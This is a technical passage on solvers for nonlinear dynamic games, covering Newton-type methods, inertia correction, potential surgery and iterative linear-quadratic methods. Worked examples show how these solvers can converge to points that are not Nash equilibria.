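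$$\nabla_{u^i_k}g^i_k+\Big(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial u^i_k}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda^i_{k+1}=0.$$

In the squared game from the previous section, the next state is $x=u^2$ and player 1's Lagrangian is $(x-1)^2+0.18(u-1)^2+b(u-v)^2+\lambda(u^2-x)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives $\lambda=2(x-1)$, and doing the same for $u$ gives $0.36(u-1)+2b(u-v)+2\lambda u=0$. Substituting for $\lambda$ in the second equation gives the same condition on $u$ as before.

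Stacking the conditions of all $N$ players gives one system, $r(y)=0$, where $y$ collects every state, control and multiplier. The vector $r(y)$ is the residual. Newton's method starts from a guess, replaces $r$ with its linear approximation there, and solves

$$\nabla r(y)\,\Delta y=-r(y)$$

for the step $\Delta y$. It adds the step to $y$ and repeats until the residual is nearly zero. Close to a solution where the matrix $\nabla r$ is invertible, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at every step. Inequality constraints complicate this because nobody knows in advance which ones will be active, so a solver has to keep revising a guess or approach the boundary gradually.

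These systems are large. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) solves traffic games with 20 stages, in which each car has four state variables and two controls. An eight-car game has 960 states and controls, 640 equations for the dynamics and 2,240 collision constraints. Most entries of the matrix are zero, because the dynamics link each stage only to the next, and fast solvers exploit this. ALGAMES (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) uses this sparsity, handles the inequalities with a penalty method, and stops once the first-order residual is small.

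Di and Lamperski instead eliminate the states and compute each Newton step with a backward pass through the stages. The work per step then grows linearly with the horizon, whereas a general-purpose method that ignores the stages needs work that grows with the cube of the horizon.

In continuous time, Pontryagin's principle plays the role of the KKT conditions. The multipliers become functions of time that obey a differential equation. The state is known at the start and the multipliers at the end, so the two sets of equations form a boundary value problem, which is usually hard to solve. Pontryagin's principle is also somewhat stronger than the KKT conditions, since each player's control must minimise, at every instant, the running cost plus the multipliers times the rate of change of the state. Domínguez Corella and Hernández-Lerma (2019), in *The maximum principle for discrete-time control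 systems and applications to dynamic games*, derive a discrete-time version that requires only a zero derivative. Their conditions are necessary for an optimal plan, and to make them sufficient they assume, among other things, a convex set of plans and an objective that is concave in the plan. For a player minimising a cost, this means the cost must be convex in the plan, and nonlinear dynamics can make it nonconvex.

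### A zero residual at a maximum

Start Newton's method on the squared game at $u=v=0$. Player 1's slope there is $-0.36$, so player 1 would gain by increasing $u$. Player 2 is already matching player 1 and has a slope of zero. The equations for the first step are

$$(-3.64+2b)\,\Delta u-2b\,\Delta v=0.36,\qquad -2\,\Delta u+2\,\Delta v=0.$$

The second equation gives $\Delta v=\Delta u$. The terms in $b$ then cancel, leaving $\Delta u=-0.36/3.64$, or about $-0.099$. The next step brings both $u$ and $v$ to within a millionth of $-0.1$.

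Newton's method moved player 1 in the wrong direction. The first step cut the residual from 0.36 to about 0.004 but raised player 1's cost from 1.18 to about 1.198. This happened because Newton's method solves for a point where the slope is zero, and estimates the distance to that point by dividing the slope by the slope's rate of change. Where this rate is negative, the nearest zero may be at the top of a hump, and the step leads uphill.

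At the point Newton's method converges to, the second derivative of player 1's cost in $u$ is $-3.52+2b$. If $b$ is below 1.76, this is negative and player 1 is at a local maximum of its cost. The players' choices stay equal after every step, so Newton's method takes the same steps and ends with the same zero residual whatever the value of $b$. With $b=0.1$, player 1 could lower its cost by any small change in $u$, while with $b=2$ the same point is a global Nash equilibrium.

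*Pooling problems under perfect and imperfect competition* (Papageorgiou, Harwood and Trespalacios, 2022) includes a small abstract game in which a continuum of points satisfies the first-order conditions without being equilibria. Player 1 chooses any number $x_1$ to minimise $x_1^2x_2$, and player 2 chooses any $x_2$ to minimise $x_2^2x_1$. Both first-order conditions reduce to $x_1x_2=0$, so every point on either axis satisfies them, but only the points where neither number is negative are equilibria. At $(-3,0)$, for example, player 2's objective is $-3x_2^2$, which player 2 can lower without limit by moving $x_2$ away from zero.

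First-order conditions can be even less informative. In another game studied by Papageorgiou and colleagues, each player chooses which markets to enter within a budget. To write KKT conditions for these yes-or-no decisions, the researchers represent each one by a number $x$ with the constraint $x(1-x)=0$. They prove that every combination of affordable choices then satisfies the KKT conditions, however bad it is for the players. This happens because the derivative of $x(1-x)$ is 1 at $x=0$ and $-1$ at $x=1$, so some multiplier always cancels the slope of the cost.

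Researchers sometimes accept false solutions in exchange for a smaller system. Lee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference*, study players who rank their objectives strictly, so a lower-ranked objective matters only in choosing among options that are best for the higher-ranked ones. The usual method replaces the problem at each level with its KKT conditions, so each extra level at least doubles the number of variables. Lee and colleagues drop some of these conditions, so the system's size grows only polynomially. Every local equilibrium still satisfies the smaller system, but in nonlinear games other points may satisfy it too, so they add a second-order condition to certify the answer.

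### Why there may be nothing to descend

With a single player, the solver can avoid climbing to a maximum by checking the cost after each step and shortening or redirecting any step that raises it. In a game, a step changes everyone's controls together and may lower one player's cost while raising another's, so the solver needs some other measure of progress.

Some games have a potential function, a single function whose change under any one player's deviation matches the change in that player's cost, exactly or up to a fixed positive factor. In the squared game, player 1's cost is a potential function. Player 2 affects it only through $b(u-v)^2$, which is $b$ times player 2's cost, so any move by player 2 that lowers its own cost also lowers player 1's.

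Under gradient play, each player repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of their own cost. From $u=v=0$, player 1 moves right and player 2 follows. They can stop only where $u=v$ and the slope of player 1's cost is zero, and the only such point to the right of the start is $(1,1)$. So gradient play reaches the best equilibrium from the same starting point where Newton's method fails.

Gradient play has the opposite weakness. For $b\ge1.80$, the point $(-0.1,-0.1)$ is a global Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by moving alone. But whatever the value of $b$, moving both players together by a small amount in either direction lowers the potential function, so gradient play moves away from this point after almost any small disturbance. It will therefore almost always miss this equilibrium, which Newton's method can find.

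Di and Lamperski call the requirement of a potential function very restrictive. Papageorgiou and colleagues have a potential function when prices fall linearly with the quantity sold, so they can write the producers' KKT conditions as those of a single optimisation problem. They consider this difficult, if not impossible, when demand is nonlinear.

Players with opposing interests have no potential function. Suppose player 1 chooses $u$ to minimise, and player 2 chooses $v$ to maximise,

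$$f(u,v)=-\tfrac12u^2+c\,uv-v^2,\qquad c>0.$$

Player 1's cost is $f$ and player 2's is $-f$, so their mixed second derivatives are $c$ and $-c$. A potential function's mixed derivative would have to be a positive multiple of both, which is impossible.

The point $(0,0)$ is stationary but not a local equilibrium. With $v=0$, player 1's cost is $-u^2/2$, so any move away from $u=0$ lowers it. The game has no equilibrium, because player 1 can lower the cost without limit whatever player 2 does.

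Even so, if $c$ is greater than $\sqrt2$, gradient play with small enough steps converges to $(0,0)$ from any start. Take $c=2$ and suppose $u$ is slightly above zero. At first player 1 gains by increasing $u$ further. But player 2 gains by raising $v$ towards $u$, and once $v$ is more than half of $u$, player 1 gains by reducing $u$ again. As the players keep adjusting, $(u,v)$ spirals into $(0,0)$.

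Mazumdar, Ratliff, Jordan and Sastry developed much of the theory of *non-Nash attractors*, points that attract a solver but are not equilibria. *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that every strict local equilibrium of a zero-sum game attracts gradient play, but other stationary points may attract it too. One of the paper's test functions has three local equilibria and four attractors, so at least one attractor is not a local equilibrium.

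For two-player zero-sum games there is a remedy. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry proposed *local symplectic surgery*, which adjusts gradient play so that only local equilibria attract it. Gupta and colleagues reach the same goal by a different route. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the two players' slopes. In a zero-sum game, the entries that link the players have opposite signs, so they cancel when $J$ is added to its transpose:

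$$J+J^\top=2\begin{pmatrix} f_{uu}&0\\0&-f_{vv}\end{pmatrix}.$$

This leaves only each player's own curvature. Gupta and colleagues design an update that, near a stationary point, depends on this sum alone. If the point is not a local optimum for at least one player, the update moves away from it, however strongly the players interact. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that if the method converges, it converges to a strict local equilibrium. They do not prove that it converges from every starting point, and it cannot converge in a game like the one above, which has no equilibrium. In games that are not zero-sum, the linking entries usually do not cancel, so this argument does not apply.

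Many solvers measure progress by the size of the residual, which can be computed in any game. But the residual goes to zero at every kind of stationary point, so a solver that steadily reduces it may be converging to a maximum.

### The second-order test

A solver needs second derivatives to tell a minimum from a maximum. Di and Lamperski give separate conditions for convergence and for local equilibrium. Newton's method converges quickly to a stationary point from nearby if the derivatives are smooth enough and the joint matrix is invertible at that point. To guarantee that the point is a strict local equilibrium, they also assume that each player's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in that player's own controls, is positive definite. The joint matrix can be invertible even when this assumption fails, as it is at $(-0.1,-0.1)$ in the squared game.

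With constraints, the test must cover the directions in which the player can move. For their constrained methods, Di and Lamperski count a player as at a local minimum if the player's slope is not zero at a solution of the first-order conditions. This is valid for a single control pressed against a limit, but not in general. Suppose a player minimises $u_1-u_2^2$ subject to $u_1\ge0$. The first-order conditions hold at $(0,0)$, because the slope in $u_2$ is 0 and, although the slope in $u_1$ is 1, the limit prevents the player from reducing $u_1$. The player can still lower the objective by changing $u_2$.

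Zhang and Tsiotras use the standard second-order condition. Let $H^i$ be the second derivatives of player $i$'s Lagrangian in that player's own states and controls, and let $A^i$ contain the first derivatives of the player's dynamics and active constraints. A direction $p$ keeps those constraints satisfied, to first order, if $A^ip=0$. A KKT point is a strict local equilibrium if, for every player,

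$$p^\top H^i p>0\quad\text{for every }p\neq0\text{ with }A^ip=0.$$

This version assumes that every active constraint has a positive multiplier.

Finding all those directions is expensive in a large problem, so Zhang and Tsiotras count eigenvalues instead. The *inertia* of a symmetric matrix is the number of its positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. They form player $i$'s KKT matrix

$$M^i=\begin{pmatrix}H^i&(A^i)^\top\\A^i&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

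If the player has $d$ state and control variables and $t$ independent active constraints, the condition holds exactly when the inertia is $(d,t,0)$. A standard factorisation of the matrix gives the signs of the eigenvalues without computing their values.

For player 1 in the squared game, the variables are $x$ and $u$, and the only constraint is $u^2-x=0$. At $(-0.1,-0.1)$, the matrix is

$$M^1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-1\\0&2b-3.6&-0.2\\-1&-0.2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

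With two variables and one constraint, the test requires an inertia of $(2,1,0)$. The determinant is $3.52-2b$. If $b$ is below 1.76, the determinant is positive and the inertia is $(1,2,0)$, so the test fails. The test passes if $b$ is above 1.76. This agrees with the curvature calculated earlier after eliminating the state.

A true equilibrium can fail the strict test, which requires positive curvature. At the equilibrium $(3,0)$ in Papageorgiou and colleagues' game, player 1's cost is zero whatever player 1 does, so its curvature is also zero. Every equilibrium of that game fails the strict test because at least one player's curvature is always zero. Papageorgiou and colleagues require only that the curvature is not negative, and in this game that condition selects exactly the equilibria. In other games it can let in false ones, since a function such as $u^3$ has zero slope and zero curvature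 at $u=0$, which is not a minimum.

### Two solvers that correct the step

A solver that runs the test only at the end can detect a failure but cannot prevent it. Zhang and Tsiotras have published two methods that also change the Newton step during the solve.

The inertia-corrected Newton method tests each player's KKT matrix at every iteration. If a matrix fails, the solver adds $\epsilon I$, with $\epsilon > 0$, to that player's $H^i$. It uses a binary search to find nearly the smallest $\epsilon$ that makes the matrix pass, then computes the Newton step for the whole game with the changed matrices. The solver keeps the correction small because a large one would turn Newton's step into a short gradient step and lose most of the method's speed. When the residual is close to zero, the solver tests every player's KKT matrix again without the correction and reports the result.

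To see why this repels the solver from a false point, suppose the players do not interact and one of them has curvature $\nu<0$ in some direction. Close to the stationary point, an ordinary Newton step removes the whole of any small displacement in that direction. The corrected step multiplies it by

$$1-\frac{\nu}{\nu+\epsilon}=\frac{\epsilon}{\nu+\epsilon},$$

which is greater than 1, so the solver moves away. Zhang and Tsiotras prove that this remains true if the interaction between players is weak enough. Near a strict local equilibrium that meets the usual regularity conditions, no correction is needed and the method keeps Newton's fast convergence.

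In the squared game, strong interaction between the players can undo the correction. With the state eliminated, the smallest possible correction brings player 1's own curvature almost to zero. The interaction with player 2 then dominates the equations, and each step near $(-0.1,-0.1)$ multiplies the displacement from that point by about $1-1.76/b$. If $b$ is below 0.88, this factor exceeds 1 in absolute value and the solver moves away. If $b$ is between 0.88 and 1.76, the solver converges to $(-0.1,-0.1)$ even though player 1 is at a local maximum. With $b=1.2$, for example, it converges there from $u=v=0$, and the final test correctly rejects the answer.

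The other method, **constrained potential surgery** (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026, *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*), changes the joint matrix instead of each player's own. It splits this matrix, which governs the players' states and controls, into a symmetric part $S$ and a skew-symmetric part $A$, which changes sign when transposed. It then factorises $S$ as $LDL^\top$, where $D$ is diagonal, and replaces every negative entry of $D$ with its absolute value, leaving $A$ unchanged. Zhang and Tsiotras took the idea partly from local symplectic surgery.

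They prove that the resulting step always points against the players' stacked slopes. In a game with a potential function, a small enough step would therefore lower that function. In other games, the stacked slopes are not the slope of any one function, so the proof does not show that the solver makes progress towards an equilibrium.

The unchanged part $A$ can still hold the solver at a false point. In the zero-sum game above,

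$$S=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&c\\-c&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Potential surgery replaces the $-1$ with 1. The step then multiplies the displacement in $u$ by $4/(c^2+2)$. The solver escapes from $(0,0)$ when this factor is greater than 1, which happens for $c<\sqrt2$, and converges there for $c>\sqrt2$. The inertia-corrected method has the same threshold, since its factor is about $2/c^2$. So when $c=2$, both methods, like gradient play, end at a point where player 1 could gain by any small move.

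Zhang and Tsiotras acknowledge this limitation and compare it to a known effect in mechanics, in which rotational forces stabilise an otherwise unstable balance, much as spinning keeps a top upright. They prove that potential surgery moves away from a false point if the negative curvature is large enough compared with the square of the rotation's strength.

### How often the solvers reached a verified local equilibrium

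Zhang and Tsiotras tested the inertia-corrected method on two traffic games with two to eight cars. In one, the cars merge into a single highway lane, and in the other they cross an intersection without signals. For each setting, they ran 100 trials with random initial positions and speeds and measured the share of converged runs that passed the second-order test.

Without the correction, Newton's method often stopped at points that failed the test, particularly with more cars. The correction significantly raised the share that passed, but many single runs in the merging game still failed. Zhang and Tsiotras then allowed up to ten random starting guesses and kept the first solution that passed. This succeeded in every case with two to seven cars and in 98% of cases with eight. They conclude that the starting guess was the main obstacle in these games. With or without the correction, their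 solver was also much faster than ALGAMES and the iterative linear-quadratic solver in both games.

They tested constrained potential surgery on 100 random merging scenarios for each number of cars, again from two to eight, and allowed each run 30 iterations. As they added cars, fewer runs converged, and a smaller share of the converged runs passed the test. Potential surgery slightly reduced the share of runs that converged but significantly increased the share of those that passed. The total number of verified equilibria also rose, so the method must have led some runs that would have ended at false points to better answers, rather than only keeping them from converging.

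These benchmarks provide little evidence about the case in which the methods are known to fail. In the merging games, each car's cost includes a term for the other cars' positions, to represent competition. But each car's controls move only that car, so the term has no effect on what the car should do. The cars therefore influence one another only through the collision constraints. In the potential surgery paper, all the cars also share the same multipliers for those constraints, which makes the joint matrix symmetric. Its rotational part is therefore zero, and the game has a potential function, the sum of the cars' own costs. The results show that potential surgery helps a solver avoid false points in a difficult nonconvex problem, but not how it performs when players' interests produce rotation, as in a pursuit or a game where one car gains directly from slowing another.

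Zhang and Tsiotras also ran both methods on miniature race cars. The first replanned for four cars within about 130 milliseconds, and the second replanned for six in 120 milliseconds on average. For the six-car races, they ran two copies of the solver at once from different starting guesses. Planners for a single vehicle commonly start the solver from the previous plan, but they warn that in a race this may keep producing plans aimed at closing the gap between rival cars instead of going around them.

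### False equilibria that pass

A solver whose results always pass the second-order test could still return a profile that is not a global equilibrium. At $(-0.9,-0.9)$ in the squared game, player 1's curvature is $6.08+2b$ and player 2's is 2. Both are positive for every $b$, so the profile always passes the test. Yet for $b<0.2$ player 1 can gain by crossing to the other side of the hump. The test misses this because it uses only derivatives at $-0.9$, which don't determine the cost at $0.9$.

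When $b=0.1$ and the methods in this section start at $u=v=0$, they end at three different points. The calculations eliminate the state and use full steps for every method except gradient play, which uses small ones.

| Method | First move | End point | Passes the second-order test | Global equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | 0.1 to the left | $(-0.1,-0.1)$ | no | no |
| Gradient play | to the right | $(1,1)$ | yes | yes |
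| Inertia-corrected Newton | 1.8 to the left | $(-0.9,-0.9)$ | yes | no |
| Constrained potential surgery | 0.1 to the right | $(1,1)$ | yes | yes |

The inertia-corrected method works as intended. It avoids player 1's local maximum and returns a point that it correctly certifies as a local equilibrium, but player 1 could still gain from a large change in strategy.

Discrete choices are an extreme case. In Papageorgiou and colleagues' market-entry game, a player either enters a market or stays out, so there are no small deviations to test. Every affordable combination of choices is therefore a local equilibrium, and only comparing each player's choice with that player's other options can show whether the combination is a Nash equilibrium.

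## Repeated linearisation and what it leaves out

The Newton-type solvers in the previous section use second derivatives of the dynamics to distinguish a minimum from a maximum. Iterative linear-quadratic methods discard those derivatives. Each iteration then takes little computation, and the approximate game usually has a single equilibrium that the solver can compute exactly. But the approximation can turn a player's local maximum into a minimum, so the solver may accept a point that is not a local equilibrium of the original game.

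### One iteration

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues adapted their method from the iterative linear-quadratic regulator, a standard solver for problems with one decision-maker. It starts from a guess at every player's strategy and repeats five steps:

1. Simulate the real, nonlinear dynamics under the current strategies. This gives a trajectory with states $\bar x_k$ and controls $\bar u_k^i$.
2. Replace the dynamics with a linear approximation around that trajectory. If $\delta x_k$ and $\delta u_k^i$ are small departures from it, then $\delta x_{k+1}\approx A_k\,\delta x_k+\sum_j B_k^j\,\delta u_k^j$, where $A_k$ and $B_k^j$ hold the first derivatives of $f_k$.
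3. Replace each player's cost with a quadratic approximation in the same departures.
4. Solve the resulting linear-quadratic game by working backwards from the last stage.
5. Move part of the way towards that solution.

The solution in the fourth step is a rule for each player, $\delta u_k^i=-K_k^i\,\delta x_k-\alpha_k^i$. The gains $K_k^i$ solve the linear equations given earlier for linear-quadratic games. The constant terms $\alpha_k^i$ solve the same equations with the slopes of the costs on the right-hand side. Rowold (2023), in *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios*, writes out the recursion in discrete time. Each player's value matrix follows from the next stage's by

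$$P_k^i=Q_k^i+\sum_j (K_k^j)^\top R_k^{ij}K_k^j+F_k^\top P_{k+1}^iF_k,\qquad F_k=A_k-\sum_j B_k^jK_k^j .$$

These are the coupled Riccati equations, which reduce to the ordinary Riccati equation of control theory when there is only one player. With several players, each player's matrix depends on everyone's gains, so the solver has to compute them all together.

For the fifth step, the solver simulates the real dynamics again with the controls

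$$u_k^i=\bar u_k^i-K_k^i(x_k-\bar x_k)-\eta\,\alpha_k^i,\qquad 0<\eta\le1 .$$

Setting $\eta=1$ applies the full solution of the approximate game, while $\eta=0$ would reproduce the old trajectory.

The computation per iteration grows with the cube of the number of players and the cube of the state dimension. In the crossing game with two cars and a pedestrian, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' method took less than 8 milliseconds per iteration on a 2017 laptop, and less than a quarter of a second in total. They also ran it on a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people. The robot replanned every quarter of a second, and each solve took under 50 milliseconds.

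### Why the steps have to be short

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that full steps often make the method diverge, because the new trajectory lies so far from the old one that the approximations no longer hold. For example, suppose the robot that travels one metre in whatever direction it is pointing should end up 0.8 metres ahead of its starting point, and the current guess is a heading of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees to the left. That heading takes it 0.995 metres forward. Near this heading, the forward distance falls by only about 0.1 metres per radian of further turn, so the linear approximation calls for a further turn of 1.95 radians. The robot would then point about 118 degrees to the left and end up 0.46 metres behind its starting point. A tenth of that step would have brought it closer to the target than the current guess does.

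Fridovich-Keil and colleagues find that a small fixed step, such as $\eta=0.01$, usually converges, but it is slow. Even in an exactly linear-quadratic game, each iteration removes only 1% of the remaining distance to the solution, so 37% is left after 100 iterations. Small steps also make it hard to know when to stop, because the trajectory may barely change between iterations even when the solution is still far away.

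Because the players' costs can move in opposite directions, the solver cannot choose its step length by checking that the cost falls. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues instead suggest shortening the step until the trajectory changes by less than a set amount. This keeps the approximation accurate but does not measure progress.

Another substitute is the sum of everyone's costs. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an iterative linear-quadratic solver that accepts a step only if it does not raise this sum. This rule can prevent a solver from reaching an equilibrium. In the overlap game from the first section, the sum is lowest when both drivers remove 0.4 seconds, which is not an equilibrium. A solver with this rule would stall there, because every move away raises the sum. The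 paper reports stalls for 11 of 96 vehicles in one test and 13 in another, although these may have other causes.

### What the method accepts as a solution

The method has reached a fixed point when all the constant terms $\alpha_k^i$ are zero, since further iterations then leave the trajectory unchanged. The strategies there are a global Nash equilibrium of the linear-quadratic game around that trajectory. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues warn that these strategies need not be even a local equilibrium of the original nonlinear game.

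The two-player game with $x=u^2$ shows why. Its costs are already quadratic in $x$, $u$ and $v$, so the method only has to approximate the dynamics. Around a current value $\bar u$ it uses

$$x\approx\bar u^2+2\bar u\,(u-\bar u).$$

(Fridovich-Keil and colleagues leave out mixed second derivatives between players' controls, which rarely matter in their applications, but say that a solver could include them. The mismatch term $b(u-v)^2$ has one, so the calculations here do.)

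With this straight line in place of the parabola, player 1's cost has curvature $8\bar u^2+0.36+2b$ in $u$. At $\bar u=-0.1$ that is $0.44+2b$, which is positive for every $b$. The real curvature there is $-3.52+2b$. The difference of 3.96 comes from the slope of the cost times the curvature of the dynamics, and the linear approximation sets the curvature of the dynamics to zero. So if $b=0.1$ and the solver starts at $(-0.1,-0.1)$, it stops at once and reports an equilibrium, even though player 1's cost is at a local maximum and player 1 could lower it by moving either way.

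To see whether the solver would ever arrive there from elsewhere, solve the approximate game. Player 2 matches player 1, so $v=u$ and the terms in $b$ cancel. A full step then takes $\bar u$ to

$$u_{\text{new}}=\frac{4\bar u^3+4\bar u+0.36}{8\bar u^2+0.36}.$$

The derivative of this expression at a fixed point is the factor by which a full step multiplies a small displacement from it.

| Fixed point | Real curvature for player 1 | Curvature in the approximation | Factor per full step |
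|---|---|---|---|
| $(-0.1,-0.1)$ | $-3.52+2b$ | $0.44+2b$ | 9 |
| $(-0.9,-0.9)$ | $6.08+2b$ | $6.84+2b$ | about 0.11 |
| $(1,1)$ | $8.36+2b$ | $8.36+2b$ | 0 |

Full steps therefore quickly move away from $-0.1$ and settle at $-0.9$ or $1$. Shorter steps also move away from $-0.1$, because the factor there becomes $1+8\eta$, which is still above 1. The solver accepts the false point $-0.1$ only if an iterate lands exactly on it.

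Every start to the left of $-0.1$ leads to $-0.9$, however, and every start to the right leads to 1. A start at $-0.5$ reaches about $-0.907$ in one step and $-0.901$ in the next. If $b$ is below 0.2, player 1 could gain by moving from there to the other side of the hump. This gain doesn't appear in the approximation, which replaces player 1's two-valley cost with a single-valley parabola.

Starting from $u=v=0$, the iterative linear-quadratic method jumps straight to the best equilibrium, $(1,1)$, whereas Newton's method ends at the false point. The iterative method's success here is partly luck. The slope of $u^2$ is zero at $u=0$, so in the approximation player 1 cannot affect the state. The players can then only match each other at player 1's preferred value, which happens to be 1.

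A different game with the same dynamics draws the solver into a false point from every start. Let

$$J^1=(x-1)^2+(u+3v)^2,\qquad J^2=(v-u)^2,\qquad x=u^2 .$$

Player 2 wants to match player 1, while player 1 wants to be on the opposite side of zero from player 2. Solving the approximate game as before gives $u_{\text{new}}=\bar u/2$. Each full step halves $u$, so the solver converges to $(0,0)$ wherever it starts. With $v=0$, though, player 1's cost is $u^4-u^2+1$, which has a local maximum at $u=0$. Moving $u$ to about $0.71$ or $-0.71$ lowers the cost from 1 to 0.75. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, player 2 stays at 0 and player 1 picks one of these two values at random, with equal probability.

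With one player and one control, the solver cannot settle at a maximum in this way. If the real curvature is $c$ and the approximate curvature is $h>0$, a full step multiplies a small displacement by $1-c/h$. At a maximum where $c$ is negative, this factor is greater than 1, so the solver moves away. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also attribute the problem to the coupling between players, and note that the single-player method converges to local minima.

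### The hallway experiment

The hallway study from the first section tested how much the starting guess matters. The corridor's walls are 0.75 metres from its centre line, and each of the three people wants to stay at least 1 metre from the others. Each person has a position, a heading and a speed, so the state has 12 dimensions. The game lasts ten seconds and has 100 stages. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran the solver for 100 iterations from each of 500 random, wavy control sequences.

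Six runs did not converge and were replaced with runs from new random starts. The starting guess alone determined which of the three clusters a run ended in. Five runs ended outside the clusters, on trajectories in which people pass within half a metre of each other.

Those five outliers are probably poor local solutions. Coming closer than 1 metre adds a penalty proportional to the square of the shortfall, rather than violating a hard constraint, so at half a metre the penalty is a quarter of what it would be if two people occupied the same spot. A trajectory can balance this penalty against the effort of walking around someone, and small changes may not improve it even if a different route would.

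The experiment shows that the solver converges reliably in a moderately difficult game, but Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did not test whether any player could gain by deviating from the trajectories it found.

Rowold found a similar dependence on the starting guess in a simulated race, where a faster car approaches a slower one from behind. Rowold solved the game with both an open-loop and a feedback version of the method, starting each from zero controls. The slower car moves aside a little in the feedback solution but blocks the faster car in the open-loop one. When Rowold started the open-loop version from the feedback solution, it stopped after one iteration and returned the same trajectory. The kind of equilibrium therefore can't fully explain the blocking manoeuvre, which came at least partly from the starting guess. Rowold attributes the result to the game having several equilibria.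 Open-loop and feedback equilibria usually follow different trajectories, so the match may also mean that the cars interact too weakly along this trajectory for the difference to matter.

### Errors in how players expect others to react

In a game with several stages, the missing curvature also affects the feedback rules. Suppose player A moves first and sets the state to $x_1=a$. Player B sees the state and chooses $w$, which makes the final state $x_2=x_1+w^2$. A minimises $a^2+x_2^2$ and B minimises $w^2+(x_2-1)^2$.

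As long as $x_1$ is below $1/2$, B's best choice is $w^2=1/2-x_1$, which brings the final state to $1/2$. A therefore cannot influence the final state and should spend no effort trying. The feedback equilibrium is $a=0$ with $w\approx\pm0.71$, and A's cost is 0.25.

Starting from $w=1$, full steps of the iterative linear-quadratic method converge to $a\approx-0.14$ and $w\approx0.80$. Near that point, B's best response reduces $w$ by about 0.62 for each unit increase in the state, but the approximate rule reduces it by only 0.45. If B followed the approximate rule, A could lower the final state a little by lowering $a$, so $a=-0.14$ looks worthwhile. Against B's best response, that choice raises A's cost to 0.27. The fixed point is not even a stationary point of the feedback game, since A could lower its cost by moving $a$ slightly towards zero.

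**Differential dynamic programming** corrects the slope in this example by keeping the second derivatives of the dynamics. It works backwards like the iterative linear-quadratic method, but at each stage it includes these derivatives in a quadratic approximation of each player's whole remaining cost. B's rule then has the right slope, and the fixed point with $w>0$ is the true equilibrium.

In *Differential Dynamic Programming for Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, Di and Lamperski (2018) extended this method from single-player problems to games with any number of players and any mix of interests. They state that it converges as fast as Newton's method if it starts close enough to a strict local open-loop equilibrium where the joint matrix of second derivatives is invertible. They argue that the two methods' steps differ only by an amount proportional to the squared distance from the equilibrium.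 In their later paper, they extend the claim to any stationary point with an invertible matrix and add that the resulting feedback rules form an approximate local feedback equilibrium.

The overlap game is a counterexample to the claim about open-loop equilibria. Its open-loop equilibrium is $a=b=1/3$, and it meets all the conditions. But the backward pass inserts B's reaction rule into A's cost, so a single step from $(1/3,1/3)$ takes the players to the feedback equilibrium, $a=1/5$ and $b=2/5$. Newton's method would stay at $(1/3,1/3)$. The argument fails because the two steps are not close. It is sound for a single player, whose open-loop and feedback solutions follow the same trajectory.

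Keeping the curvature also means that it can again be negative. Di and Lamperski add a multiple of the identity matrix whenever the smallest eigenvalue of a player's approximation falls below a threshold, and they found this correction essential in practice. They tested two versions of their method on a ten-stage game in which an owner wants a dog to stay in one place and the dog follows the owner. The two versions ended on different trajectories from the same start. Di and Lamperski attribute this to the fixed correction and a start far from equilibrium, and they note that different starts may lead to different equilibria when a game has several.

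With three or more stages, second derivatives are no longer enough. Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021) explain why in *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, for games that also place constraints on the players. A player at an early stage must know how the others' later controls will respond to the state, so the first-order conditions contain the slopes of the later rules. Finding the slope of an earlier rule means differentiating those conditions, which requires the second derivatives of the later rules, and these require third derivatives of rules later still. For a game with $K$ stages, the exact conditions at the first stage involve derivatives of order $K$.

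Laine and colleagues end this chain by setting the second and higher derivatives of later rules to zero, and call the result a *quasi-Nash* equilibrium. When the costs are convex and the dynamics and constraints are linear, the rules are piecewise linear, so every quasi-Nash solution is a true equilibrium. In other games, the error starts at the third stage from the end and tends to grow as the computation works backwards. Laine and colleagues expect the quasi-Nash and true trajectories to differ considerably in general, but consider the quasi-Nash solution the closest approximation that is feasible to compute.

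A quasi-Nash solution also does not have to pass any second-order test, so a player may be at a maximum rather than a minimum. The solver chooses its step length to reduce the residual of the approximate conditions, and it reports failure if no step does so. In a lane-changing game with three cars and 100 stages, the solver took four main iterations and reduced its residual measure from 96 after the first to about 0.00002 after the last. This shows that the solver can satisfy its own conditions, but not how far the answer is from a real feedback equilibrium, which would take too much computation to find.

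### Moving the nonlinearity into the costs

For some systems, a change of variables makes the dynamics exactly linear. In the two-stage game above, B could choose $z=w^2$ instead of $w$. The final state is then $x_1+z$, the costs are still quadratic, and the solver finds $a=0$ in one full step.

**Feedback linearisation** does this for many robots and vehicles. Take a vehicle with heading $\theta$ and speed $v$, whose controls are its turning rate $\omega$ and its acceleration $a$ along the direction of travel. Choose instead the accelerations $z_1$ and $z_2$ that it should have along two fixed axes, and compute the real controls from them:

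$$\omega=\frac{-z_1\sin\theta+z_2\cos\theta}{v},\qquad a=z_1\cos\theta+z_2\sin\theta .$$

The position then responds linearly to $z_1$ and $z_2$, however large they are, so a long step no longer makes the approximation of the dynamics inaccurate. The formula divides by $v$, so it fails when the vehicle stands still, and the solver has to avoid very low speeds.

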